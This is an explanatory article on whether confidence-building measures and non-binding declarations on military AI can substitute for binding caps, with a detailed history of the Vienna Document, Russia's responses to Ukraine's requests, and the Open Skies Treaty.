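# Confidence-building measures and political declarations on military AI as substitutes for caps

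## Confidence-building measures, political declarations and caps

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, recommend targets, steer vehicles and handle administration. Governments worried about where this leads can agree to limit what the systems may do or how many each side may field, as they once did with tanks and missiles. Or they can leave capabilities alone and agree to tell each other more, by exchanging data, announcing exercises, opening an emergency line or endorsing principles of responsible use. States have so far mostly chosen these milder measures.

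A confidence-building measure, or CBM, is a step states take to make others less likely to misread them, such as sharing information, giving notice or communicating, without limiting what they may own. For example, under the Vienna Document, which the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have adopted, a government that plans to field at least 9,000 troops for an exercise tells the others beforehand, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023). It may then hold the exercise. Its neighbours gain only knowledge, but that knowledge is valuable when an exercise and the start of an invasion look much the same from across the border.

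Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed on voluntary measures to notify each other of major military activities and to observe them. The practice is older than the term, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and signed an agreement on incidents between their navies at sea in 1972.

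Sources differ on whether confidence-building measures (CBMs) include limits on weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *Military confidence building measures*, lists "military constraint measures", including restrictions on the number of weapons in use, alongside hotlines and data exchanges. Under that definition a ceiling on tanks would itself be a CBM, and it would make no sense to ask whether CBMs can substitute for ceilings. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines CBMs more narrowly as voluntary, non-binding measures that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, and treats arms control as separate. This definition is useful because it excludes limits, but its requirement that CBMs be non-binding is less useful, since states have sometimes agreed to pure transparency measures by treaty.

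A political declaration is a statement of intended conduct that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, is drafting a definition of the wider class that includes such declarations. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reported that the definition covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The drafters included "as such" to leave room for indirect consequences. For instance, a non-binding text may help interpret a treaty, and it may have force under a state's domestic law.

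The most important example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and which 32 states had endorsed by 1 November of that year. Among other things, the endorsing states hold that a military should be able to disengage or switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks state in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that it adds no obligations under international law. The declaration also sets no limit on how capable a system may be.

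A cap is a binding ceiling on a military capability. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited NATO and Warsaw Pact countries to a combined 40,000 battle tanks in the area it covered, and also capped their armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. For AI, a cap would restrict what a system for a given military task may do, or how many such systems a state may field. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 treaty by which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their means of launching nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent. START had detailed technical rules and elaborate verification, meaning checks by inspection or observation on whether a state's declarations are true. Some proposals for AI go further. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation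 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would bar parties from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, or permitting work that materially advances toward it. This is in effect a cap of zero, though on general systems rather than specialised military ones.

### Binding and limiting

Whether a commitment is legally binding is a separate question from whether it limits anything, and all four combinations occur. Discussions of these instruments often treat the two questions as one. The table includes the main agreements on military AI, among them the documents of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which governments held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña between 2023 and 2026.

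| | Limits forces, capabilities or their use | Leaves them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | CFE Treaty (1990); START (1991) | Open Skies Treaty (1992) |
| Not legally binding | US–China statement on nuclear decisions (2024) | Vienna Document (1990, latest version 2011), apart from some constraints on large exercises; US-led Political Declaration (2023); REAIM summit documents (2023–2026); US–China AI dialogue and incident channel (2026) |

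The Open Skies Treaty is the clearest example of a treaty that bound its members without limiting or reducing their weapons. It required them to let unarmed observation aircraft fly over their entire territories, as the Congressional Research Service sets out in *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

In a 2024 US–China statement, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Read literally, this rules out leaving that decision to AI, but neither government took on a legal duty. Their arrangement of September 2026 is weaker still. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a communication channel for incidents involving "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI of all kinds. Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no mechanism for enforcement or verification.

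Two of the placements need a qualification. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes the Vienna Document as politically binding, which means that governments have accepted it as a commitment but nobody can enforce it as law. It doesn't limit military holdings but does constrain large-scale exercises, as the OSCE noted in *A new start for the Vienna Document* (2010), so it goes slightly beyond confidence-building. The states that endorsed the Political Declaration accepted burdens on how they test and oversee their systems, which may slow a programme down but set no upper limit on what it can produce.

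Whether an agreement is legally binding has been a poor guide to how long states stay in it. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which is binding, in November 2020. Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in New START, a binding successor to the 1991 START treaty, and in March 2022 it permanently stopped implementing the non-binding Vienna Document. Verification doesn't require a binding agreement either, since the Vienna Document provides for inspections.

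### Narrow AI and decisive strategic advantage

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as finding submarines or software flaws, and may be far better at it than any person. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level but was of no use for anything else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) contrasts narrow AI with artificial general intelligence, which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In practice the two overlap. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, notes that a general system could do military work directly or help to build better narrow systems.

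A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that one state can impose its will on its rivals and they can no longer resist effectively. Sources differ on how long the lead must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds the requirement that the leader be able to sustain its position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress became explosive.

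In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly be a decisive advantage over another nuclear power. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that a decisive advantage requires the leader to undermine its rival's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. They had superintelligence in mind, and this standard would be hard for a narrow tool to meet.

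The most direct way AI could undermine nuclear deterrence is by finding submarines. Deterrence between large nuclear powers depends on some weapons surviving a first strike, and missile submarines survive because nobody can locate them. A system that could pick out the faint traces of a hull in masses of sensor data would remove that protection. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "transparent ocean" and add that AI might also pinpoint mobile launchers on land. The attacker would still need to find and destroy nearly every boat at about the same time, since a single survivor can carry enough warheads to devastate a country. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such a search even if a superintelligence ran it. On the other side, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that navies are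 slow to replace their submarines. Work on the first US Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A navy therefore could not respond to a sudden breakthrough in detection by building new boats. It might use decoys, noise or different patrol routes, and whether submarines stay hidden seems to depend largely on whether cheap measures like these would keep pace with detection.

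Software flaws offer another route. In a scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that finds and exploits weaknesses in code at scale could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure. They class such a cyberweapon as subnuclear because the victim can still retaliate. It would become decisive only if it also reached the government's nuclear command networks. Rendall and colleagues think AI could threaten those networks, and they worry about a state entering a confrontation unaware that an intruder has already compromised its systems. They grant that AI could also improve cybersecurity. A defender with a similar tool can find the same flaw and patch it, so any advantage depends heavily on who looks first and how quickly the other side makes repairs.

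Faster targeting has the most evidence behind it but the weakest case for being decisive. AI can shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it, and Lonergan notes that militaries have already used such tools in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. A state that always struck first might win a conventional war quickly, but that would not disarm a nuclear opponent. The more likely harm is that leaders in a crisis would have less time to decide.

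Patell and Guest conclude that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible even with AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. The case for a single narrow tool is weaker. But fear of such an advantage can do damage even if no state attains it. A government that believes a rival is about to gain the power to destroy it may see preventive war as the lesser evil. Outsiders may also overestimate what a government controls. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

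### Three dangers

"The danger of military AI" covers at least three different things, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

One risk of military AI is that an accident or misreading leads to a war nobody set out to start. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) follows the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in dividing this risk into three kinds. In an accident, the system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, the system works, but leaders or operators use it inappropriately and make a situation worse. In unintentional conflict, states can't signal clearly to each other because they are uncertain how algorithms will behave.

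Arms racing is a different problem because each side builds in response to the other, and both may see the situation accurately. The harms include the money spent, the growing automation of warfare, and what Rendall and colleagues call a race to the bottom on safety practices.

The final one is lasting dominance, in which one state gains a decisive strategic advantage and keeps it. This can happen without any misunderstanding, since the weaker side may know exactly how far behind it is.

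States designed CBMs to prevent accidents and misreading. According to Puscas, the early measures of the Cold War dealt mainly with the risk of surprise attack, and in a 2018 resolution the UN General Assembly still described their purpose as preventing the "unintended and accidental outbreak of hostilities". Supporters also claim that CBMs help with arms racing. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs holds that they help to reduce excessive accumulations of arms and can prepare the ground for disarmament, and according to the OSCE article, the Vienna Document makes the long-term development of forces easier to predict. Claims that CBMs prevent dominance by one state are hard to find. The open question about this weaker alternative to caps is how far measures designed to prevent misreading can also slow an arms race or keep one state from gaining a lasting lead.

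### Why states settle for less

Caps on AI are hard to write. An inspector can count tanks in a depot, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", and existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Suppose two navies wanted to cap submarine-finding software. They would have to agree on a performance limit and a test that both trusted. Each would then have to let the other examine software that its owner can copy in minutes and has strong reasons to hide. Foundation models, the large general systems that developers adapt to many tasks, add another difficulty. Shoker and colleagues note that new capabilities in these models often come to light only in testing after training, so negotiators would be trying to limit capabilities that the developers themselves discover late.

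Political will is another obstacle. Shoker and colleagues observe that states dislike agreements that expose their capabilities, and are even less likely to limit themselves without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. In 2021 France's Defence Ethics Committee advised continued research into autonomy in weapon systems, partly because an enemy might develop lethal autonomous weapons. The two leading AI powers are even less willing to accept restraint. President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Lonergan judges that the 2026 dialogue and incident channel would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, which is probably a large part of why both governments could accept them.

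CBMs require a smaller commitment than a treaty. They can involve fewer negotiating parties and start small, and a government that joins one does not stake its full credibility on it. Shoker and colleagues also see it as an advantage that states can easily modify or discard CBMs. This flexibility is useful for a technology that changes every few months, but it is equally useful to a government that wants to stop answering questions.

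Governments disagree about whether confidence-building measures (CBMs) are enough. Puscas found that states with very different aims supported CBMs in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Pakistan argued that CBMs complement legally binding rules but cannot replace them, while Türkiye wanted to give CBMs priority and proceed step by step.

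## The Vienna Document: exchanging military data and announcing exercises

The Vienna Document is more detailed than most confidence-building measures and has a long record to judge it by. European states developed it over 36 years, used it routinely for two decades, and then had to rely on it while Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border.

### From Helsinki to Vienna

Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, explains in the OSCE's magazine that fear of a surprise attack under cover of an exercise shaped the measures of 1975. Under the *Helsinki Final Act* of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the OSCE's predecessor, a state was to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, and could invite foreign observers. The Soviet Union was to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontier. The scheme rested, in the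 words of the text, "upon a voluntary basis".

States used that freedom. Richter counts 72 large manoeuvres announced between 1975 and 1986. Observers attended 47 of them, under tight restrictions, and 19 of the 53 smaller exercises that states also announced. He attributes the poor results to the politics of the time, including the Soviet war in Afghanistan, martial law in Poland and the dispute over intermediate-range missiles.

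Negotiators tried again in Stockholm from January 1984. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) recounts that delegations spent the first eighteen months arguing over whether to issue general declarations, which the Soviet Union and its allies wanted, or agree on concrete measures, which NATO wanted. In late summer 1986 the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspections on its own soil, and the delegations agreed on a text within weeks. The conference had to end by 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and adopted the document on the 22nd.

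The Stockholm Document doubled the notice period to 42 days, roughly halved the troop threshold and covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals. It also gave every state the right to inspect another whose compliance it doubted, and the host could not refuse. States carried out the first observations in 1987. Richter reports that they could confirm compliance and that contacts between officers helped build trust.

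The Soviet Union accepted inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to change its policies, so the new openness was at least partly a result of better relations rather than of the measures themselves. Richter similarly concludes that states could strengthen the early measures only once they shared a general understanding about détente.

The first Vienna Document followed in 1990, adding a yearly exchange of military data and a procedure for asking about unusual activity. The 1992 version lowered the threshold for announcing an exercise to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, where it remains. The table compares the two Cold War texts with the version now in force, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011).

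| | Helsinki (1975) | Stockholm (1986) | Vienna (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before an exercise | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size at which a state must announce it | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Size at which it must invite observers | None; invitations are voluntary | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet or Russian territory covered | 250 km from the European frontier | As far as the Urals | As far as the Urals |
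| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year |
| Yearly information | None | Calendar of exercises | Calendar, forces, weapons, deployment plans and budgets |
| Time to explain unusual activity | No procedure | No fixed deadline | 48 hours |

The 2011 version also has thresholds for armoured vehicles and artillery, and lower ones for landings by sea or air. Most of the tightening happened between 1986 and 1992. The main figures for exercises and inspections have hardly changed since then, although European armies have become much smaller.

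### What states tell each other every year

By 15 December each state sends all the others a description of its forces, valid from 1 January. CVCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2012), an online copy of the 1990 text, sets out the format. States list their land forces down to the brigade or regiment, a unit of a few thousand soldiers at most. For each unit they give its name, its place in the chain of command, the coordinates of its peacetime headquarters, its authorised strength and how many tanks, helicopters, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces of each type it has. They give similar details for air units, including the airfield where each is based.

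Under later versions, states describe their equipment as well as count it. Under the 1992 text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, states report whether a new type of armoured vehicle has night vision, extra armour or snorkelling gear for crossing rivers. They also supply side, top and front photographs of each weapon type. For vehicles that look like troop carriers but do another job, the photographs must show the inside. The first state to field a new type of major weapon in the area must demonstrate it to the other states.

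States also report which major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year and whether these will add to existing stocks or replace them. Within two months of approving a defence budget, a government shares the budget's main categories, and other states then have two months to send questions.

Other states can check the data on a state's forces by visiting units in their barracks, which the document calls evaluation. Under the 2011 text, a state must accept one such visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits. A state with 300 units would have to accept five visits, covering fewer than 2% of its units. But the host can't know long in advance which units the visitors will pick, so falsifying the data for any of them is risky.

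The data have limits that matter in a crisis. They record where units are based in peacetime and how many soldiers they are authorised to have, which may differ a good deal from the actual number. Russia reports nothing about units based east of the Urals, although it can move them west by rail. The exchange also excludes warships. The data mainly give a neighbour a baseline. If a brigade listed in one region turns up in another, the neighbour has grounds to ask why.

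In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto wants states to draw on the document for confidence-building measures on military AI, although software is much harder to list than tanks.

### One exercise under the rules

Suppose a state plans a ten-day exercise with 14,000 troops for next September. By 15 November of this year, it enters the exercise in a calendar that goes to all the other states. The entry gives the exercise's purpose, area, planned length, expected number of troops and the 14-day window in which it will begin.

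The state sends a formal notification at least 42 days before the exercise starts, listing the level of command, the number of tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters, the planned air sorties, and the dates and map coordinates of each phase. Because the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops, the state must also invite observers from all the other participating states, each of which may send two.

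The observers are there to confirm that the activity is not threatening. CVCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2012) reproduces the 1986 rules for their visit, which later versions largely kept. The host briefs the observers at the start and then daily, gives them a map, takes them to see major combat units and lets them speak to commanders. The host also decides where they go and may keep them out of restricted sites.

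A neighbour that still has doubts can ask for an inspection, over which the host has much less control. The host must answer within 24 hours. Under the Stockholm rules, up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and had 48 hours to search the area named in it, from the ground, the air or both. They brought their own cameras and binoculars. The host could dispute the reasons for an inspection but could not delay it on those grounds. Afterwards the inspecting state sent its report to every other government.

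No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. All the other members share these three, so if three of them inspect a state in spring, nobody can insist on inspecting it in autumn.

The document also has some rules that restrict exercises as well as publicising them. At Stockholm these were mostly longer notice periods. A state had to announce an exercise of more than 40,000 troops in the calendar for the year before, and one of more than 75,000 two years ahead. The 2011 text limits frequency as well:

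- one exercise of more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any three years
- six a year with between 13,000 and 40,000 troops, of which three may exceed 25,000
- three at the same time with more than 13,000 troops each.

These limits are weak because few European armies could reach them. The limits also do not cap the size of the largest exercise, so a state that gave the required notice could still assemble 100,000 troops once every three years.

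### Snap exercises and split exercises

The duties depend heavily on the numbers a state declares. If the exercise in the example had 12,800 troops, the host would have to announce it but would not have to invite observers. With 8,900 troops and few enough tanks, the host would not have to announce it.

One gap is that the 42-day rule doesn't apply to exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops, because six weeks of public notice would defeat the purpose of a readiness test. The state announces such an exercise when the troops start moving, and must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption is reasonable from the army's point of view, but a neighbour sees large forces moving without warning, which the document is supposed to prevent.

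Richter points out that the Stockholm rules prohibited surprise exercises above 40,000 troops, since a state had to list anything that large in its calendar. The rule has done little to prevent them. On 26 February 2014, as Russian forces were taking control of Crimea, President Putin ordered a readiness check that Russia's defence minister said involved about 150,000 troops. If that was one activity, it was far above the threshold.

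The other gap is that a state could present one large exercise as several smaller ones. The thresholds apply to forces in the same exercise under "a single operational command". A general staff could hold five exercises in the same week, each with 8,000 troops and its own commander, and have 40,000 troops in the field with no duty to report any of them. To prove that the five were really one exercise, another state would need to see the orders, which inspectors have no right to see.

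Zapad 2021, a joint Russian and Belarusian exercise held that September, shows how widely official troop figures can differ. Belarus announced about 12,800 troops on its own territory, just under the 13,000 that would have required it to invite observers. Russia's defence ministry said the whole exercise would involve up to 200,000 people. For the previous Zapad, in 2017, the two governments had declared 12,700 troops.

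The gap between 12,800 and 200,000 does not by itself prove a breach. The lower figure covers only Belarus, while the higher one includes Russian training grounds and forces at sea, and may include many people whom the document doesn't count. Defence ministries also like to quote large totals to impress their public and their rivals. But two declarations in a row fell a few hundred short of the threshold, which suggests that planners had it in mind. The neighbours had no formal right to observe any of it, although Russia itself was advertising one of the largest exercises in Europe for decades.

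### Ukraine's three requests

The procedure for unusual activities should close these gaps, because it has no threshold. It covers any "unusual and unscheduled" military activity that is militarily significant, takes place away from the troops' normal locations and worries another state. That state can request an explanation, and the state conducting the activity has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can call a meeting with the other government, and then one with all participating states, each within 48 hours. The whole sequence can finish in about a week. Nobody rules on who is right, and a state that refuses to answer faces no penalty.

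Ukraine first used the procedure in 2014, while Russia was massing troops near its eastern border. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE* quotes the US mission to the OSCE as saying that Russia failed to provide detailed information. Other parts of the document still functioned. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, by October 2014, 27 states had carried out 19 verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states had carried out five in Russia. But inspectors could not work in the parts of Ukraine that the government no longer controlled, where the fighting was taking place. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) adds that OSCE military personnel could not get into Crimea, which Russia was annexing.

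The next request came on 7 April 2021, during a build-up along the border and in Crimea. Ukraine's ambassador to the OSCE, Tsymbaliuk (2021), put the build-up at 110,000 troops. Russia replied on 9 April, within the deadline, that it "does not engage in any significant military activity" that the document required it to report, according to Kyiv Post. Russia did not attend the meeting that Ukraine called for 10 April. The UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3* records that a member of the Russian delegation did sit in on a joint session of the OSCE's two standing bodies on 14 April. The US delegation complained to the OSCE that Moscow had claimed its actions "required no further explanation".

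Russia replied as if Ukraine had asked whether it had to announce an exercise, which depends on thresholds. Ukraine had asked it to explain an unusual activity, which a state must do when another state expresses concern, as Ukraine plainly had. But the Vienna Document lets the state that receives the request decide how to answer, so Russia could treat the two duties as the same without penalty.

Russia did accept a Swiss inspection in Voronezh and Belgorod, two regions near the Ukrainian border, according to the Arms Control Association. Most of the troops later returned to their bases, although Kyiv Post, citing US intelligence, reported that much of their equipment stayed behind. In November troops began to gather again.

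In January 2022 Russia stopped accepting inspections and visits to verify its data, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. On 11 February Ukraine used the procedure again. According to Interfax-Ukraine, it asked for the activity's purpose, precise location and end date, the units involved and their command, and the types of equipment they had. States give nearly the same details in an ordinary notification, so they would have been quick to provide for a real exercise.

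Russia did not answer within 48 hours. By then, some 130,000 Russian troops were near the border, and Ukraine asked for a meeting, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Seeks Urgent Russia-OSCE Meeting Over Troop Buildup* (2022). The Ukrainian public broadcaster Suspilne reported that Russia circulated a letter after the deadline, which Ukraine dismissed as late and without substance.

According to the state news agency TASS, the Russian delegation publicly called the request groundless because the exercises were "routine and scheduled". It did not attend the meeting on 15 February. The Russian position, according to an account in Embassy Life, was that the truly unusual activity was Ukraine's concentration of troops, which Russia accused of shelling civilians in Donbas almost daily.

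The word "scheduled" matters because the procedure covers only unscheduled activity. But if Russia had scheduled an exercise on anything like that scale, it had to give the other participating states 42 days' notice and invite them to observe. Russia's position is consistent with the document only if the 130,000 troops were taking part in many separate exercises, each below the thresholds.

On 16 February Ukraine asked for another joint session of the two OSCE bodies, as Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reported the next day. Russia invaded on 24 February, 13 days after Ukraine's earlier request.

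### Did the procedure fail?

The argument that the Vienna Document failed is that Ukraine asked three times and never received a useful answer. Russia faced no penalty under the document for refusing, and in two of the three cases its troops later took Ukrainian territory. The US delegation told the OSCE in 2021 that such measures only work when the participating states "value transparency". If so, the document works between states with little reason to fear each other, but not when one of them has something to hide.

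Defenders can reply that this asks too much of it. The Stockholm text gives its purpose as reducing the danger of war through "misunderstanding or miscalculation", and neither caused the war of 2022. On this view, the procedure did its job even though war followed, because it gave Russia an easy way to reassure its neighbours, and Russia's refusal showed all the other members that something was wrong.

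This is the better description of what the procedure can do, but the warning it gave was weaker than the comparison suggests. Russia brushed off Ukraine's questions in much the same way in April 2021 and February 2022. Most of the troops went home in 2021, but Russia invaded in 2022. A government relying only on Russia's refusal to answer could not have told the two situations apart. Governments also did not need the procedure to learn about the troops, because newspapers had already published estimates of their number. They did not know what Russia intended to do with the troops, and a notification form would not have revealed it.

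Russia's changed treatment of inspections was probably the more informative sign. Russia admitted Swiss inspectors in 2021 but turned inspectors away from January 2022. Even this was ambiguous at the time, because the pandemic was a plausible excuse for cancelling foreign visits. The sign would have been clearer if the Vienna Document had specified when a state may suspend inspections and what it must offer instead.

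There is no comparable case in which the Vienna Document clearly prevented a war, and one would be hard to recognise. When a state answers a question and its neighbour is reassured, no notable event follows. The three Ukrainian requests show what the procedure does when a government is hostile or bluffing. They are weak evidence of how often routine notifications have kept an ordinary exercise from causing alarm, which was the drafters' main purpose.

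### Blocked reform and the document today

Governments knew about the gaps long before 2022. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a resolution that called for lower thresholds so that the rules would reflect modern warfare. The OSCE says the 2011 version ended an 11-year deadlock, but that version left the substantive changes for later. Governments then missed the 2016 date for reissuing the document, and Shakirov (2019), in *Vienna Document Update Awaiting Better Days*, found little progress in the two years that followed.

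Western states wanted tighter rules, while Russia preferred to keep applying the existing ones. In 2019 Germany and 33 co-sponsors, among them every NATO member, submitted a package of changes. The German Federal Foreign Office says Russia "categorically rejected" it. In December 2020, 43 states called for an update, again without result. The OSCE decides by consensus, so one government's objection was enough to block the changes.

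A reformed document would have helped against evasion. Lower thresholds would have made it harder to split an exercise or to stop just short of 13,000 troops, and more inspections would have given the neighbours a better view in the years before 2022. But reform would not have stopped Russia from openly refusing to comply with the procedure that Ukraine used in 2022, which had no threshold to lower.

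Russia has taken no part since March 2022, and in 2023 it also declined to send its yearly data. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have fought each other in recent years, apply the document only to a limited extent. In December 2025 the German Federal Foreign Office still described it as applicable to all 57 states and pointed to the large number of visits and inspections that continue in the rest of the OSCE area. Many of these are between allies or friendly neighbours, who gain practice and contacts but already had little to fear from each other.

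Belarus chose to announce the kind of exercise that worries its neighbours most, even though it is Russia's ally and let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory in 2022. In February 2025 its defence ministry told the other members about a snap readiness exercise, including its aims, timing and number of troops, according to BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025). BelTA, the state news agency, described the notice as voluntary. Belarus gave up very little by sending it, and its neighbours could not be sure that it was complete.

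## The Open Skies Treaty: observation flights open to all members

The Vienna Document relies mostly on what governments report about their own forces. In 1955 US President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed a more direct approach, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other fly over their territory and take photographs. He wanted to guard "against the possibility of a great surprise attack", as quoted in the OSCE's *20 years of Open Skies*. The Soviet Union refused. According to the Congressional Research Service, it considered overflights equal to espionage and believed the United States had more to gain. It was probably right that the United States would gain more, since the United States was the more open country and had less left to reveal.

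President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites, so neither would learn much from flying over the other. The OSCE's *Open Skies* credits the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, with the proposal to include all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Governments signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, but it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. Every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year had to ratify it first, and Russia did so only after Vladimir Putin became president.

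### From request to photographs

Each member must accept a quota of flights every year and may not carry out more than that itself. The United States had to accept 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Mid-sized states such as Germany and Ukraine had to accept 12, and Portugal two. No member could use more than half of its flights on the same country, which limited the United States to 21 a year over Russia. The members shared out the flights each autumn in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna that decides by consensus.

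The timetable for a flight comes from the treaty's articles, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002).

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 72 hours before arrival | The observing state notifies the host and all other members |
| Within 24 hours of the notice | The host acknowledges it and says whether it will supply the aircraft |
| After arrival | The observers hand over a plan with the route and altitude |
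| Within 4 hours of receiving the plan | The host accepts the plan or proposes changes |
| 8 hours after the plan | If the two sides still disagree, the observers may cancel without losing a flight from their quota |
| At least 24 hours after the plan | The flight begins |
| Within 96 hours of arrival | The flight ends |
| Within 7 days of the observers' departure | All members receive a report on the mission |

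The host learns the route only after the observers arrive. It can ask for changes because of weather, the state of an airfield or a breach of the rules, but it cannot keep the observers away from any part of its territory. The Congressional Research Service notes that three days' notice gives a host time to suspend sensitive activities. Richter (2020), in *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty*, argues that the schedule leaves too little time for major troop movements. Both can be true, since moving a prototype into a hangar takes much less time than moving a division.

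The observers normally bring their own aircraft, which the host may inspect before the flight. The host may also send its own monitors on board. If the host doesn't want a foreign aircraft overhead, it can supply its own, but it must fit the best sensors the treaty permits and let the observers inspect them. In either case, the aircraft may not intercept electronic signals, transmit images during the flight or circle over one spot.

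The treaty limits the sensors' ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still appear separate. It may be no finer than 30 centimetres for photographs and video, 50 centimetres for heat-sensing infrared scanners, and three metres for radar, which works through cloud. At 30 centimetres an analyst can tell a battle tank from other armoured vehicles and distinguish types of missile. The sensors must also be commercially available to all members, so a technically advanced state can't use the flights to collect much more than other members can. According to Richter, members had not yet introduced the infrared and radar equipment as of 2020.

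After the flight, the two sides seal the film or tape in each other's presence, and both can have a full set of the images. Every other member may then buy copies, so a small country with a quota of two flights could get pictures from dozens of other flights.

Members had flown 836 missions by December 2011 and about 1,500 by October 2019, or more than 80 a year. About 500 were over Russia and Belarus. NATO members had little interest in inspecting each other. The United States flew nearly three times as many missions over Russia as Russia flew over the United States.

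### A picture that both sides accept

When the United States signed the treaty, most analysts expected it to add little to what satellites already provided. Its main value was to members without satellites. The Congressional Research Service quotes former Secretary of State George Shultz, who called the flights "their only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery". Many of these countries could not afford a suitable aircraft either. Nine of them, including Belgium, Canada and Spain, shared a sensor pod that they moved between their aircraft, and others joined their allies' missions. Aircraft could also photograph from below the clouds, and observers could choose a route to suit the situation instead of waiting for a satellite to pass.

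The images could also settle arguments that secret intelligence cannot. Suppose the United States uses a satellite photograph as evidence when it tells a meeting in Vienna that Russian armour is gathering near a border. Showing the original may reveal how good the satellite is, so the US delegation may show a degraded version or only describe it. The other delegations must then trust that the Americans chose and interpreted the picture honestly, and Russia can call it a fake. An Open Skies photograph of the same armour would come from a certified camera on an aircraft with Russian monitors aboard, and Russia would have its own copy. Richter considers this one of the treaty's most important advantages, because nobody can dispute the authenticity of images that both sides collected.

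Governments used images from the flights mainly as evidence among themselves, though they could still dispute what a picture meant, such as whether tanks were there for an exercise or an invasion. The treaty also restricts the images to its own purposes, which seems to leave little room for publishing them to win over the public.

### The flight over Ukraine in December 2018

In late November 2018, Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. Ukraine said that Russian forces were increasing near its border and asked for an observation flight. On 6 December, a US aircraft flew over the east of the country carrying American, British, Canadian, French, German, Romanian and Ukrainian observers. According to *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (Reif, 2019), this was the only flight under the treaty that year. A dispute between Russia and Georgia had prevented agreement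 on flight quotas, but two members can arrange a voluntary flight without a quota.

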